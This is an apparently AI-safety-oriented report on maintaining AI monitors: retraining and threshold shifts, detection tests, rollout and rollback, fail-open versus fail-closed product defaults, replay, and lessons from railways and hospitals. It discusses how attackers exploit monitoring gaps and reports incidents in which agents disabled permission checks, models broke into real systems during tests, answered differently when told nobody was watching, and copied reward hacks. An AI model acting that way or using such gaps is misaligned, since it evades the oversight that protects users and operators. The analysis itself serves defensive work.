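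A silent trial measures false alarms and computing load well, because ordinary requests are plentiful. It measures misses less well, because dangerous requests are rare and nobody has labelled them. The most useful results are the requests on which the two versions disagree. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which the old version blocks 730 and the new one 500, with 400 blocked by both. The old version alone then blocks 330 requests, and the new version alone blocks 100. Reviewers could read all 430 and judge which version was right, but they would still not find the dangerous requests among the 999,170 that both versions allow.

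The trial also cannot show how people and agents would react to the new version. When the old version blocks an agent's command, the agent tries something else, so the trial doesn't reveal what the agent would have done if the new version had allowed the command. Attackers likewise see only the old version's responses, so they adapt to those and cannot probe the new version for weaknesses.

Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system, partly fills this gap. Cunningham and colleagues report that about 198,000 attempts on the new system, over an estimated 1,736 hours, uncovered one serious weakness. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. But with only one discovery, the true rate could be as high as 0.028, so this comparison alone does not establish that the new system is harder to break.

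### Setting the threshold

Many monitors give each request a score and block it if the score is above a threshold. Retraining shifts the scores. A threshold of 0.8 might block 0.05% of ordinary requests with the old version and 0.005% with the new one, so developers who copy the old setting could lose much of their cover without noticing.

Cunningham and colleagues adjusted several classifiers until each refused 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, then compared how many attacks got through. This makes the comparison fair, since any monitor can catch more attacks by blocking more of everything. The right threshold for live use may differ, because it depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

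A two-stage system needs a threshold for each stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can have more false alarms because it passes flagged requests to the second stage instead of refusing them. However, if retraining doubled the share of requests that the first-stage probe passes on, from 5.5% to 11%, the second-stage classifier would need twice the capacity. Without the extra capacity, requests would have to wait or go through unchecked.

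### Rolling out and rolling back

A gradual rollout limits the harm from a fault that the tests missed, but it protects less against attackers if developers assign each request to a version at random. If 10% of requests go to a new version with a weakness, an attacker who sends the same request 20 times has an 88% chance of reaching that version at least once. Assigning whole accounts to one version or the other is safer, although an attacker can open several accounts.

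Letting both versions block requests is safer still. A request then goes through only if both allow it, so everything the old version catches is still blocked. With the refusal rates from Anthropic's systems, the pair would refuse at most 0.123% of requests. This works well for an update meant to catch something the old version misses, but it defeats the purpose of an update meant to reduce false alarms, because the old version's false alarms continue. For that kind of update, developers have to rely on reviewing the requests on which the two versions disagree.

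The FDA asks device makers whether they have criteria and a plan for rolling back an update. It makes sense to write the criteria before launch, when nobody has a failing product to defend. One criterion could be to roll back if the new version misses any of a fixed set of dangerous test requests sent to it every hour.

The old version also has to be loaded and ready. The monitor in the earlier example faces ten demands a day, so there is about a 13% chance that one would arrive during a 20-minute reload with nothing in its place. Rolling back also restores any vulnerability that the update fixed, possibly after attackers have heard about it. In that case it is better to keep the new version and run the old one alongside it.

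### When the two versions cannot run together

Two copies of a monitor can fail together if they share a network or another dependency. In November 2026, a newly installed router flooded the American air traffic control network, according to the Transportation Department's account in Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026).

If an update to the agent changes how it writes commands, the old monitor may keep running but no longer recognise a dangerous one, just as the hospital alert in Boston did not recognise amiodarone under its new code. Developers can translate the new format back into the old one until they retire the old monitor. They should also send both the old and new monitors a dangerous test command in the new format, because a monitor that cannot read the commands may look like one that has found nothing wrong.

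A developer may not have enough computing capacity to run the old and new monitors together. Anthropic's probe-based system needs only 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous generation, so running both would barely increase the computing needed for monitoring. Another design that Cunningham and colleagues tested needs 50% more than the previous generation, so running both would take 2.5 times as much computing as the previous generation alone. A developer without enough capacity can run the new version on a random tenth of requests. This is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate on a busy service, but it reveals only about a tenth of the disagreements between the two versions.

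If the monitored model is changing too, a probe trained on the old version cannot monitor the new one. The developer then has to run two complete systems, each with its own model and monitor, and move users from one to the other. Rolling back the monitor also requires rolling back the model.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

Retraining can change a monitor's decisions on cases nobody meant to affect. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that become incorrect.

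Suppose the old monitor catches 900 of 1,000 known dangerous cases and the new one catches 930. The new version may have gained 60 cases and lost 30, a negative flip rate of 3.3% (30 of the 900 the old version caught). If the set contains 40 attempts to delete backups, and the old version caught 35 of them but the new one catches only 5, then all 30 lost cases are backup deletions. The new monitor would miss most of these attempts despite catching more dangerous cases overall.

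*Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) illustrates the same problem with two hypothetical updates to a detector of malicious phone apps. Both have the same effect on overall accuracy, but one loses one case in ten and the other loses three.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) explains that, in classification tasks, negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories, and can affect even cases the old model was confident about. Teaching a monitor to recognise a new kind of misuse may be such an update, so it could make the monitor miss other kinds it used to catch.

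*RAGFlip* (2026) measured such losses in search systems that find passages for a language model to answer from. In one question set, an older keyword search put a relevant passage in its top ten results for 6,484 questions. A newer search model lost 143 of these, or 2.2%. The loss rate was 7.6% where the old search had ranked the passage sixth to tenth, and 1.5% where it had ranked it first. But first-ranked passages were so much more common that they accounted for 74 of the 143 losses. Developers who retested only the borderline cases would have missed most of the losses.

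Of the 143 losses, 24 turned a correct final answer into a wrong one. The language model had already been answering the other 119 questions incorrectly, so losing the passage caused a wrong answer in every case where the whole system had been working.

No single warning sign reliably predicts which cases a new version will stop catching, so developers need to rerun all the stored cases and report the results separately for each kind of danger. Someone should then read every case that the old version caught but the new one misses. The test should run through the live system, as with the tank's trip, to confirm that a block actually stops the command.

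### What 59 cases can show

If a monitor catches 95% of dangerous requests, its chance of catching all of *n* independent cases is 0.95 to the power *n*. For 59 cases this is just under 5%. Catching all 59 therefore gives 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 95% of requests like those in the test. Showing 99% detection at the same confidence takes 299 cases, all caught. If the monitor misses one case, the required totals rise to 93 and 473.

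| Test cases, none missed | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence | Chance that a monitor with 99% detection passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 90% |
| 20 | 86% | 82% |
| 59 | 95% | 55% |
| 299 | 99% | 5% |

These numbers apply to each kind of danger separately, so a monitor meant to stop 12 kinds needs 708 cases to support 95% detection of each. The cases also have to be independent, because 59 rewordings of one attack provide little more evidence than a single case.

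The last column shows why a strict test tempts developers to cheat. A monitor that detects 99% of dangerous requests fails the 59-case test almost half the time, and its developers may reasonably feel unlucky and try again. But a monitor that detects only 95% has a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even with fresh cases each time. Reusing the same cases is worse, because developers learn what is in them.

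A monitor that misses 17% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's Claude Code monitor did in a small test, would pass the 59-case test about once in 60,000 attempts. For such a monitor, counting the cases that only the new version catches and those that only the old version catches is more useful than requiring a perfect score.

Even a large test can't show how the monitor will handle requests unlike those in the test. Suppose it catches 99% of familiar kinds of misuse and 20% of unfamiliar kinds. If a tenth of misuse attempts in live use are unfamiliar, it catches 91% overall. Attackers have good reason to use unfamiliar kinds more often, which would lower that rate. Developers can roughly estimate how well the monitor handles unfamiliar misuse by leaving one known kind out of the training data and then testing the monitor on that kind.

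Anthropic's figure of over 99% applies to one reported technique, so it does not show how well the new classifier handles others. Government researchers also tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong. The evidence for the biology classifier is weaker. Anthropic checked that it would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement gives no detection rate. The rate cannot be inferred from the 85% drop in diversions. If 20 of every 1,000 diverted requests had been harmful, the 150 still diverted could include all 20 or none of them.

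### Approving updates in advance

American makers of AI medical devices can get future updates approved in advance by including a predetermined change control plan in their first application to sell a device. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. An update that follows the plan needs no new application. The FDA's guidance on these plans, reissued in August 2025, is not binding (FDA, 2025).

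Several rules in FDA's 2024 text would suit any AI monitor. Developers must not have access to the test data while they build the new version. If an update fails its test and the cause is the update itself, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. FDA also asks how the maker will verify critical safety features, such as alarms, after an update.

The maker should compare each new version with both the previous one and the original, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed. If the test compared each version only with the previous one and allowed the detection rate to drop by one percentage point, ten updates could take a monitor from 95% to 85% without failing.

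One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly and detection must stay within a set margin of the original. If the retrained software can also predict instability, the maker cannot advertise this without a new application, because the plan included no method for testing it.

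Accepting slightly lower detection can make sense for an alarm that people have to answer, if it also reduces false alarms. Suppose detection falls from 95% to 93%, but nurses respond promptly to 90% of alarms instead of 80% because fewer are false. The share of emergencies that get a prompt response then rises from 76% to 84%. A monitor that blocks automatically does not gain from faster responses, although fewer false alarms may make people less likely to switch it off.

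Few makers have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one. This may be partly because the final guidance did not appear until December 2024. Of the plans the researchers examined, 72% reported all four elements they looked for, including a way of notifying users.

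This kind of plan suits routine retraining to reduce false alarms, where the developer can state the aim and the test beforehand. A plan is harder to write for misuse that nobody has discovered yet. The developer could still choose the acceptance test in advance, for example by requiring that no update reduce detection of any known kind of misuse by more than a set amount.

### Updating in a hurry

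AI tools are finding many more security flaws, which has increased the pressure to change software quickly. Microsoft's November 2026 security release addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, up from 63 a year earlier, according to Observer. AI monitors run on servers that need such fixes too, so a monitor may have to restart even when no retraining is planned.

*Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a week of failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two US government agencies. The National Security Agency said one of its classified networks went offline during scheduled routine maintenance. The director of national intelligence attributed that outage to patching that followed an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and said the patching had caused some systems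 to "not come back up" as expected. The government and several of the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or came from a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. The week shows how a fix can take down the system it was meant to protect, but not that patching in general has become more dangerous.

Microsoft traced part of its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had started deploying in the summer. A developer who deletes the old version of a monitor a week after the switch could not go back to it if a similar defect appeared months later.

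Delaying a fix for more testing is also dangerous if people are already exploiting the flaw. Suppose a monitor misses a new technique that attackers use five times a day. An untested update has a 10% chance of a fault that would let through 200 other dangerous requests before anyone noticed, or 20 on average. If a day of testing finds half of such faults, it prevents ten of those requests on average, while five attacks get through during the delay. A second day finds half of the remaining faults, so it prevents five and lets through five, and a third day would let through more than it prevents.

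A temporary measure can allow more time for testing. Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary measures against the most severe techniques as soon as it has confirmed their severity. In the example, if a crude rule added to the old monitor stops four of the five daily attacks, each day of delay lets through only one. Testing is then worthwhile for four days instead of two.

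## Running an AI system while its monitor is off

Parallel running avoids most planned gaps in monitoring, but a monitor can still crash, respond too slowly or need a restart when no second copy is ready. Developers have to decide beforehand what the agent will do during a gap, because the gap may end before anyone can discuss it.

Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 monitored actions a day and five of them are dangerous. That is one in 40,000, a much lower rate than the one in 1,000 assumed earlier. If the monitor is off for ten minutes, nearly 1,400 actions go unchecked, but there is about a 3% chance that any of them is dangerous. If it is off all day, all five dangerous actions go ahead unless something else stops them.

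### Pausing the agent or limiting what it can do

Pausing is the safest choice, and Claude Code does a version of it by denying any action on which the monitor returns no verdict. If retries keep failing, Anthropic advises users to continue with tasks that only read files and return to the blocked action later. When Anthropic's servers do the checking, the agent's turn ends after ten responses in a row without a verdict, so an agent left running overnight does not repeat the same request until morning.

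Pausing an agent is safe only if it can stop cleanly. If an agent takes a website offline for an update and then pauses because its monitor fails, the site stays offline. Developers can avoid this by having the monitor approve a group of dependent actions before the first one runs, but the monitor then has to evaluate the later actions without the results of the earlier ones.

Some work can continue while the monitor is off if the AI system has fewer permissions. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent researches and proposes changes but does not edit the source code. Another mode blocks any action that would normally need the user's approval, unless the user has approved it in advance. The agent never pauses to wait for approval, so this mode suits agents that run unattended.

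Switching to manual approval during an outage can also remove protection. Users can write rules that approve chosen commands automatically, and 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands by June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run any code. Claude Code suspends the broad rules while the monitor is in use and restores them when the user switches modes. The agent may then run programs without being monitored or asking the user for approval. The fallback procedure should tell users to narrow those rules before they switch.

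### How many reviewers it takes

People could also approve actions in the monitor's place. A reviewer who spends one minute on each action and takes no breaks can check 480 in an eight-hour shift.

| What people review | Reviews a day | People needed | Chance of including any of the five dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 200,000 | 417 | 100% |
| A random 45% | 90,000 | 188 | 95% |
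| The riskiest 2% | 4,000 | 9 | Depends on the ranking |
| A random 1% | 2,000 | 5 | 5% |

Hardly any company could find 417 reviewers at short notice. Nine is realistic, with three working on each of three shifts. The three on shift can clear 180 actions an hour, and about 167 arrive, so the queue grows by about 47 an hour while one of them is on a break. A short outage may need no reviewers, because a 20-minute gap produces only about 56 held actions, which can wait for the monitor to come back.

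While the monitor is off, something else has to pick out the riskiest 2% of actions. Simple rules could hold for human review every action that deletes data, spends money, changes access rights or sends information outside the company. If these rules catch four of the five dangerous actions, the fifth goes ahead without anyone seeing it.

Reviewers may also approve the dangerous actions they do see. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A full-time reviewer would reach 50 prompts in under an hour. If reviewers refused 13.6%, the 417 reviewers together would stop fewer than one of the day's five dangerous actions on average.

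Anthropic sells the monitor, so it has an interest in this result. The testers were also not working on their own code and were trying to finish another task. A dedicated reviewer might do much better. A company can test its own reviewers by planting fake dangerous actions in the queue and counting how many they refuse.

Asking people to approve whole plans may work better than asking them to approve single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of individual permission prompts, though some of them probably reject plans because they disagree with the design rather than because they see a danger.

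If reviewers perform as poorly as the testers did, it would be better to refuse the riskiest 2% of actions outright until the monitor is back on. In the example, this stops four of the five dangerous actions and needs no staff, but it delays almost 4,000 harmless actions.

Reviewing a random sample of actions afterwards cannot stop any of them, and it is a poor way to find rare dangers. If a sample of 2,000 actions contains nothing wrong, as many as 300 of the day's 200,000 actions could still be dangerous. Sampling is better at revealing common faults. An error affecting 1% of actions would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size.

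### Substituting a simpler filter

A list of forbidden commands can keep working when the monitor's model is unavailable. In Claude Code, rules that forbid an action apply in every mode, including the one that skips almost all other checks. But a rule that matches the text of a command can miss the same action written another way, such as a short program that deletes the same files as a forbidden deletion command.

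Another model can also stand in for the usual monitor. By default, the checks that Claude Code itself sends out go to Claude Sonnet 5. If the user's provider does not offer that model, Anthropic uses the model already doing the work, or an Opus model if the agent is a Fable model. The actions are still checked, but the monitor is less independent, because a model that misreads an instruction while working may misread it again while checking.

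### What replay can recover

A company that keeps its agents running without a monitor can record everything they do and run the records through the monitor once it is back on, which is called replay. If the monitor catches 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's earlier tests, replaying the example day would flag about four of the five dangerous actions and 800 harmless ones. Two people could review the flagged actions in a shift, but by then the actions would already have taken effect.

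Some of those effects are easier to reverse than others. In one case Anthropic describes, an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing chose a role with full administrative control, and the monitor blocked it. If the monitor had been off, a replay could have revealed the mistake and someone could have revoked the role, but they could not have undone what a person or program had already used it to do. Another agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. After a replay, someone could have taken the report down but could not have retrieved other people's copies.

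The monitor also stopped an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs). The agent had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Replay could not have recovered any unsaved work.

When the monitor replays records from the gap, it should start with the actions that someone may still be able to reverse. If it has a quarter more capacity than live traffic needs, replaying a four-hour gap takes 16 hours. The riskiest 2% of the records take only about 19 minutes, so it makes sense to replay those first.

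The records need to include whatever the monitor would have seen at the time. For example, before running a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code checks whether there are any and tells the monitor. The files may have changed by the next day, so the program has to keep making these checks during the outage and store the results. The records also need to include the full conversation, because a user's instruction not to publish something may appear only there, and the monitor can miss it if the program shortens the conversation to save space.

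Even complete records can't show what would have happened with the monitor on. An unmonitored agent builds on its mistake, so a replay may flag ten actions that all follow from one error. Counting each as a separate demand would overstate the demand rate. A replay also misses whatever the monitor would have missed live, which in the example is about one of the five dangerous actions.

### Products that fail open or closed

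Whether an unchecked request goes ahead often depends on a default that the customer has never looked at. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI models, fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request still completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow. The response has the usual success code, but the part that reports the filter's results contains an error message. Microsoft advises developers to check for this error, which lets an application discard the unfiltered answer. An application that checks only the success code will treat the answer as filtered.

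Google has opposite defaults in two products that use the same screening service, Model Armor. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform continues without screening if Model Armor is unreachable, has an error or is not available in the region. In the last case, a customer could go without screening indefinitely. In the workplace assistant Gemini Enterprise, administrators can choose either behaviour. If they leave the setting undefined, the assistant blocks all interactions during a failure, according to Google Cloud's *Enable Model Armor in Gemini Enterprise*.

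Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, can send each proposed use of a tool to an outside threat-detection service. According to Microsoft, if the service doesn't answer within one second, the agent treats the tool use as approved. In a preview version of the product, administrators can choose to block the request instead. A gateway from the software company MuleSoft checks requests with Amazon's content filters. It waits five seconds by default and rejects the request if the check fails.

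| Product | Default when the check gives no answer | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Continue | The application discards answers marked with the error |
| Google's Agent Platform | Continue | The application calls Model Armor itself |
| Gemini Enterprise | Block | The administrator chooses to continue |
| Copilot Studio | Continue after one second | The administrator chooses to block |
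| MuleSoft's gateway | Reject after five seconds | The administrator chooses to continue |
| Claude Code | Deny the action | The user approves actions by hand |

The time limit can matter as much as the default. If a threat-detection service takes longer than a second on 1% of calls, an agent that waits only one second before proceeding will take 2,000 of the example's 200,000 daily actions unchecked, even without an outage.

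### Choosing a setting

Failing open, or letting requests through unfiltered, makes sense when an outage would do more harm than the requests the filter normally stops. For a shop, a chatbot that occasionally swears is probably better than one that refuses every customer for an afternoon. Blocking everything also stops legitimate requests, and Google does not count requests blocked in Gemini Enterprise as breaches of its service guarantee, so much of the harm falls on Google's customers. Frequent interruptions may also lead users to give up on monitoring. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in the mode that skips permission checks.

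Failing closed makes more sense for an agent that can delete data or spend money. In the example, one action in 40,000 is dangerous, so blocking everything is worthwhile if a dangerous action does more than 40,000 times as much harm as delaying a harmless one. If a delay costs ten cents, the threshold is $4,000, and deleting a company's main database would usually cost far more than that.

Using different settings for different actions is often better than either. Suppose a dangerous action costs $10,000 on average, a delay costs ten cents, and simple rules put four of the five dangerous actions in the riskiest 2%. A day without the monitor would then cost:

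- $50,000 if every action continues;
- $20,000 if the company blocks every action;
- $10,400 if the company blocks the riskiest 2% and lets the rest continue.

The calculation assumes that dangerous actions are no more common during an outage than at other times. That may be wrong if the same fault affects both the monitor and the agent, for example when a network failure disables the monitor and leaves the agent with incomplete data.

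Vendors change these defaults, so customers should test them as well as read about them. A tester can disconnect the monitor in a copy of the system that holds no real data, ask the agent to delete a dummy file, and check whether it does.

### The sepsis alert at Michigan

Few published accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe both how long an AI safeguard was down and what happened during that time. One likely reason is that users rarely notice when a safeguard fails open, just as staff in Boston rarely noticed missing alerts. A safeguard that fails closed is easier to notice. In earlier versions of Claude Code, for example, an expired login could make every check fail, and the program then denied every action that needed checking until the login was renewed.

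Two older gaps are better documented. In the first, a hospital decided to switch off an AI model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is made by Epic, a medical-records software company, and hundreds of American hospitals use it. University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts increased at the start of the pandemic, even though hospitals had cancelled planned operations. In the three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, daily alerts rose by 43% while patient numbers fell by 35%, according to Fierce Healthcare, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

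Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and in April 2020 the university paused all of them. Alerts had increased, but the extra ones were not necessarily false, because the patients still in the hospital were sicker on average. The model may still have become less accurate through drift, because the mix of patients had changed.

During the pause, doctors and nurses had to recognise sepsis from their own observations and tests. They had already been doing most of this work. The model had missed 1,709 of 2,552 hospital stays with sepsis (67%) at Michigan in 2018 and 2019, according to a press summary from NHLBI, the American heart and lung research institute. It had raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and about one in eight of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. Epic defined sepsis by the treatment patients received, while the researchers used a different definition,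 so Epic's own figures for the model could differ.

The best measure of the harm the pause could have done is the number of patients whom the model caught and clinicians missed. They made up only 7% of patients with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. At Michigan's earlier rate, that is fewer than 20 patients a month, and staff would have had to act on every alert to help them all. The pandemic could have raised or lowered that number.

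Pausing the alerts was reasonable because they took so much of the nurses' time. Raising the score at which the model alerts staff would have been a compromise that kept the warnings for the patients with the highest risk scores.

### Microsoft's missing security logs

In September 2024, Microsoft lost records that its customers use to detect intruders. The incident shows what happens when a company loses the records that replay depends on, although no AI monitor failed in this case. According to the company's preliminary review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, Microsoft triggered a bug in an internal monitoring program while releasing a fix for its log-collection service. From about 23:00 UTC on 2 September, some copies of that program malfunctioned when they uploaded logs.

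Customers' services kept running and only log collection failed, according to the notice quoted by Business Insider. The notice said the fault lasted from 2 to 19 September, but CISO2CISO reported from the review that some services had problems until as late as 3 October. The affected products included Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, a security product.

Microsoft stopped the problem by rolling back a change and said it had told every affected customer. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two customers that had lost data and had not heard from Microsoft. A customer who didn't know about the gap could have seen no suspicious sign-ins and assumed there had been none.

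Business Insider reported no evidence of attacks stemming from the incident. This is only weakly reassuring, because the missing logs are among the first places an investigator would look. Replay could not fill the gap, because a restored monitor can only examine events that were recorded. Customers could still check any records they had kept elsewhere.

A company that relies on replay should therefore monitor the recorder separately. It could send a harmless test event every few minutes and raise an alarm if the event does not reach the log. That would reveal a complete failure quickly but could miss a partial one like Microsoft's. To find partial losses, the company can count actions where the agents run and compare the total with the log. If the agents took 200,000 actions and the log contains 188,000, then 12,000 are missing, and the company can look for them before it needs them for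 the replay.

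## Where the comparison with physical safety systems holds and fails

Railways, process plants and fire services developed their rules for switching off safety systems over decades of accidents, while AI developers have only a few years' experience of switching off AI monitors. Developers can save time by borrowing the older rules, but each rule is based on assumptions about the safety system and the hazard it guards against, and some of those assumptions do not fit AI.

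### Rules that carry over

The older trades agree on six rules: switch off as little as possible, name the person who decides, set a time limit, tell everyone who relies on the protection, restrict the operation, and prove afterwards that the protection works. None of these rules requires the protection to be mechanical, and American railroads already apply them to software when they upgrade the servers behind positive train control (PTC).

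Several of the rules would have shortened a long gap in protection at Anthropic, though a developer might object that software changes too often for permits and notices. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* takes the details from the company's August 2026 Risk Report, its regular assessment of catastrophic risks from its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms that outside contractors used to give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the log of what they would have flagged, much as one switch at Wang Fuk Court cut both the pumps and the alarm.

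A narrower setting would have kept the log. If the setting had expired every 14 days, someone would have had to renew it about 24 times. Sending a dangerous test request through the contractors' platform each day would have revealed the gap almost immediately. A register would not have helped, because apparently nobody knew there was anything to record. Software can enforce an expiry date and send a test request without anyone filling in a form, so frequent changes are a reason to automate the rules rather than drop them.

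Naming the person who decides is harder with AI, because an agent can remove a protection itself. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's reading of the same document, describes an agent working on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Nobody had decided that the task justified removing the checks. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have prevented this. Plants lock their bypass switches so that protections can't be removed without such a decision, and AI developers likewise need settings that agents cannot change.

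### A danger that can respond to the gap

The basic risk calculation assumes that switching off the protection does not change the demand rate. This is roughly true for a tank, apart from mistakes during maintenance, but it is false for attackers, who can try more often once they notice that a filter is off.

Suppose attackers cause all five of the dangerous actions that the earlier example company's agents attempt each day. If the attackers learn of a ten-minute gap as soon as it begins and try 20 times as often, the chance of a dangerous action during the gap rises from about 3% to 50%. But short gaps are harder to find. An attacker who sends one test request an hour has a one in six chance of discovering a ten-minute gap, but is certain to discover a four-hour one. This is a reason to make suspensions even shorter than the basic calculation suggests.

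Whether it is safe to announce an outage publicly depends on what the system guards against. Railroads can publish the hours when positive train control will be off, because publishing them does not make a train more likely to pass a red signal. A filter against misuse is more like a burglar alarm, since announcing that it is off could encourage the people it is meant to stop. The company should tell the staff and customers who have to take precautions, and wait until the filter is back on before telling everyone else.

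It is less clear whether the watched AI system would also respond. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had run the models without their usual safeguards, as is standard in such tests, and relied on isolation from the internet instead. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database.

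Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless in pursuing their tasks and tended to dismiss evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. The model was not waiting for an unguarded moment, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything. The missing boundary seems to have changed what the attacks could reach more than how hard the model tried. In this respect, the incident resembles petrol flowing into a tank that has no trip to shut off the flow.

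In follow-up questions, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer. A model's answers can therefore depend on what it is told about who will see them. It is reasonable to suspect that its actions can too, but Anthropic did not study what models do when a monitor goes down for maintenance.

A developer could test the suspicion by telling half of its agents that the monitor is off while secretly leaving it on. At the example company, each half would need eight days and about 800,000 actions to produce 20 dangerous ones, enough for a good chance of noticing a doubling in the rate of dangerous actions. The result might not apply to a real gap, because models can suspect a test. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were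 simulated.

Until someone runs such tests, developers should assume that attackers will respond when a safety system is off, and that agents might too. Developers have little reason to tell an agent that its monitor is off unless the agent needs to know in order to stop safely.

### Effects that outlast the suspension

The added risk of an overflow ends when the tank's trip returns to service. With AI agents, the added risk may continue after the safety system is back on, because an agent can keep using a method that nobody stopped while the system was off.

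The nearest evidence is *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), in which agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating. Some agents saw a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When they moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. An unmonitored action that goes through might likewise look acceptable to an agent, but Vaid did not switch off a monitor, so this too is an inference.

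The effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Of these fresh agents, 39% cheated. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. Persistence therefore doesn't always occur, but it is a danger to check for. Ending every agent's session when monitoring resumes would be an easy precaution.

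Developers should also remove bad work from any record that agents share, because many agents may still imitate an action that has been marked as wrong after a replay. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

Results from the same networks suggest that demands can become more frequent during a gap. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after a planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. If the rise was steady, 100 agents would have cheated about 82 times over the four rounds, compared with 44 times at the initial rate. Where agents read one another's work, doubling the length of a suspension could therefore more than double the harm. People also pick up bad habits when suspensions seem to go well, as the night shifts in Zurich did, but a shared record could spread such a habit to hundreds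 of agents within hours.

### A risk calculation without reliable numbers

Calculating a time limit requires a demand rate. Several recent tests counted how often models took harmful actions against out-of-bounds systems, and the results differ enormously. The second row of the table comes from ai.rud.is and the others from Anthropic.

| Test | Runs with harmful actions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's first scan of tests in which Claude could have reached the internet | 6 in about 141,000 |
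| One challenge run by the UK AI Security Institute, with internet access allowed | 10 in 122 |
| Simulated exercise with no solution inside the permitted systems, Claude Mythos 5 | About 80% |
| The same kind of exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 30% |

The rate in the second row is almost 2,000 times the rate in the first. A developer who will accept a 1% chance of a harmful action could allow 235 unprotected runs at the first rate but none at the second. The models and tasks differ, and the first scan may have missed some cases, so neither figure is the true rate for AI agents in general. The last two rows suggest the task matters a great deal. An average over many harmless tasks is a poor guide to how an agent will behave on a task it can finish only by breaking the rules.

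The monitor's failure rate is just as uncertain. Anthropic studied three incidents in depth and found that the monitor in Claude Code would have blocked two of them. One miss in three cases is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was still working out how to measure the effectiveness of automated monitors when it published its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

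Some monitors also check only a small part of the activity they are meant to cover. According to ai.rud.is, the incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all occurred in a category of traffic that the company's after-the-fact monitor samples at a rate of 0.2%. If a dangerous action takes a single request, such a monitor misses it at least 99.8% of the time. Switching it off for a day would hardly change the danger that day, though it would remove a small chance of learning about a problem.

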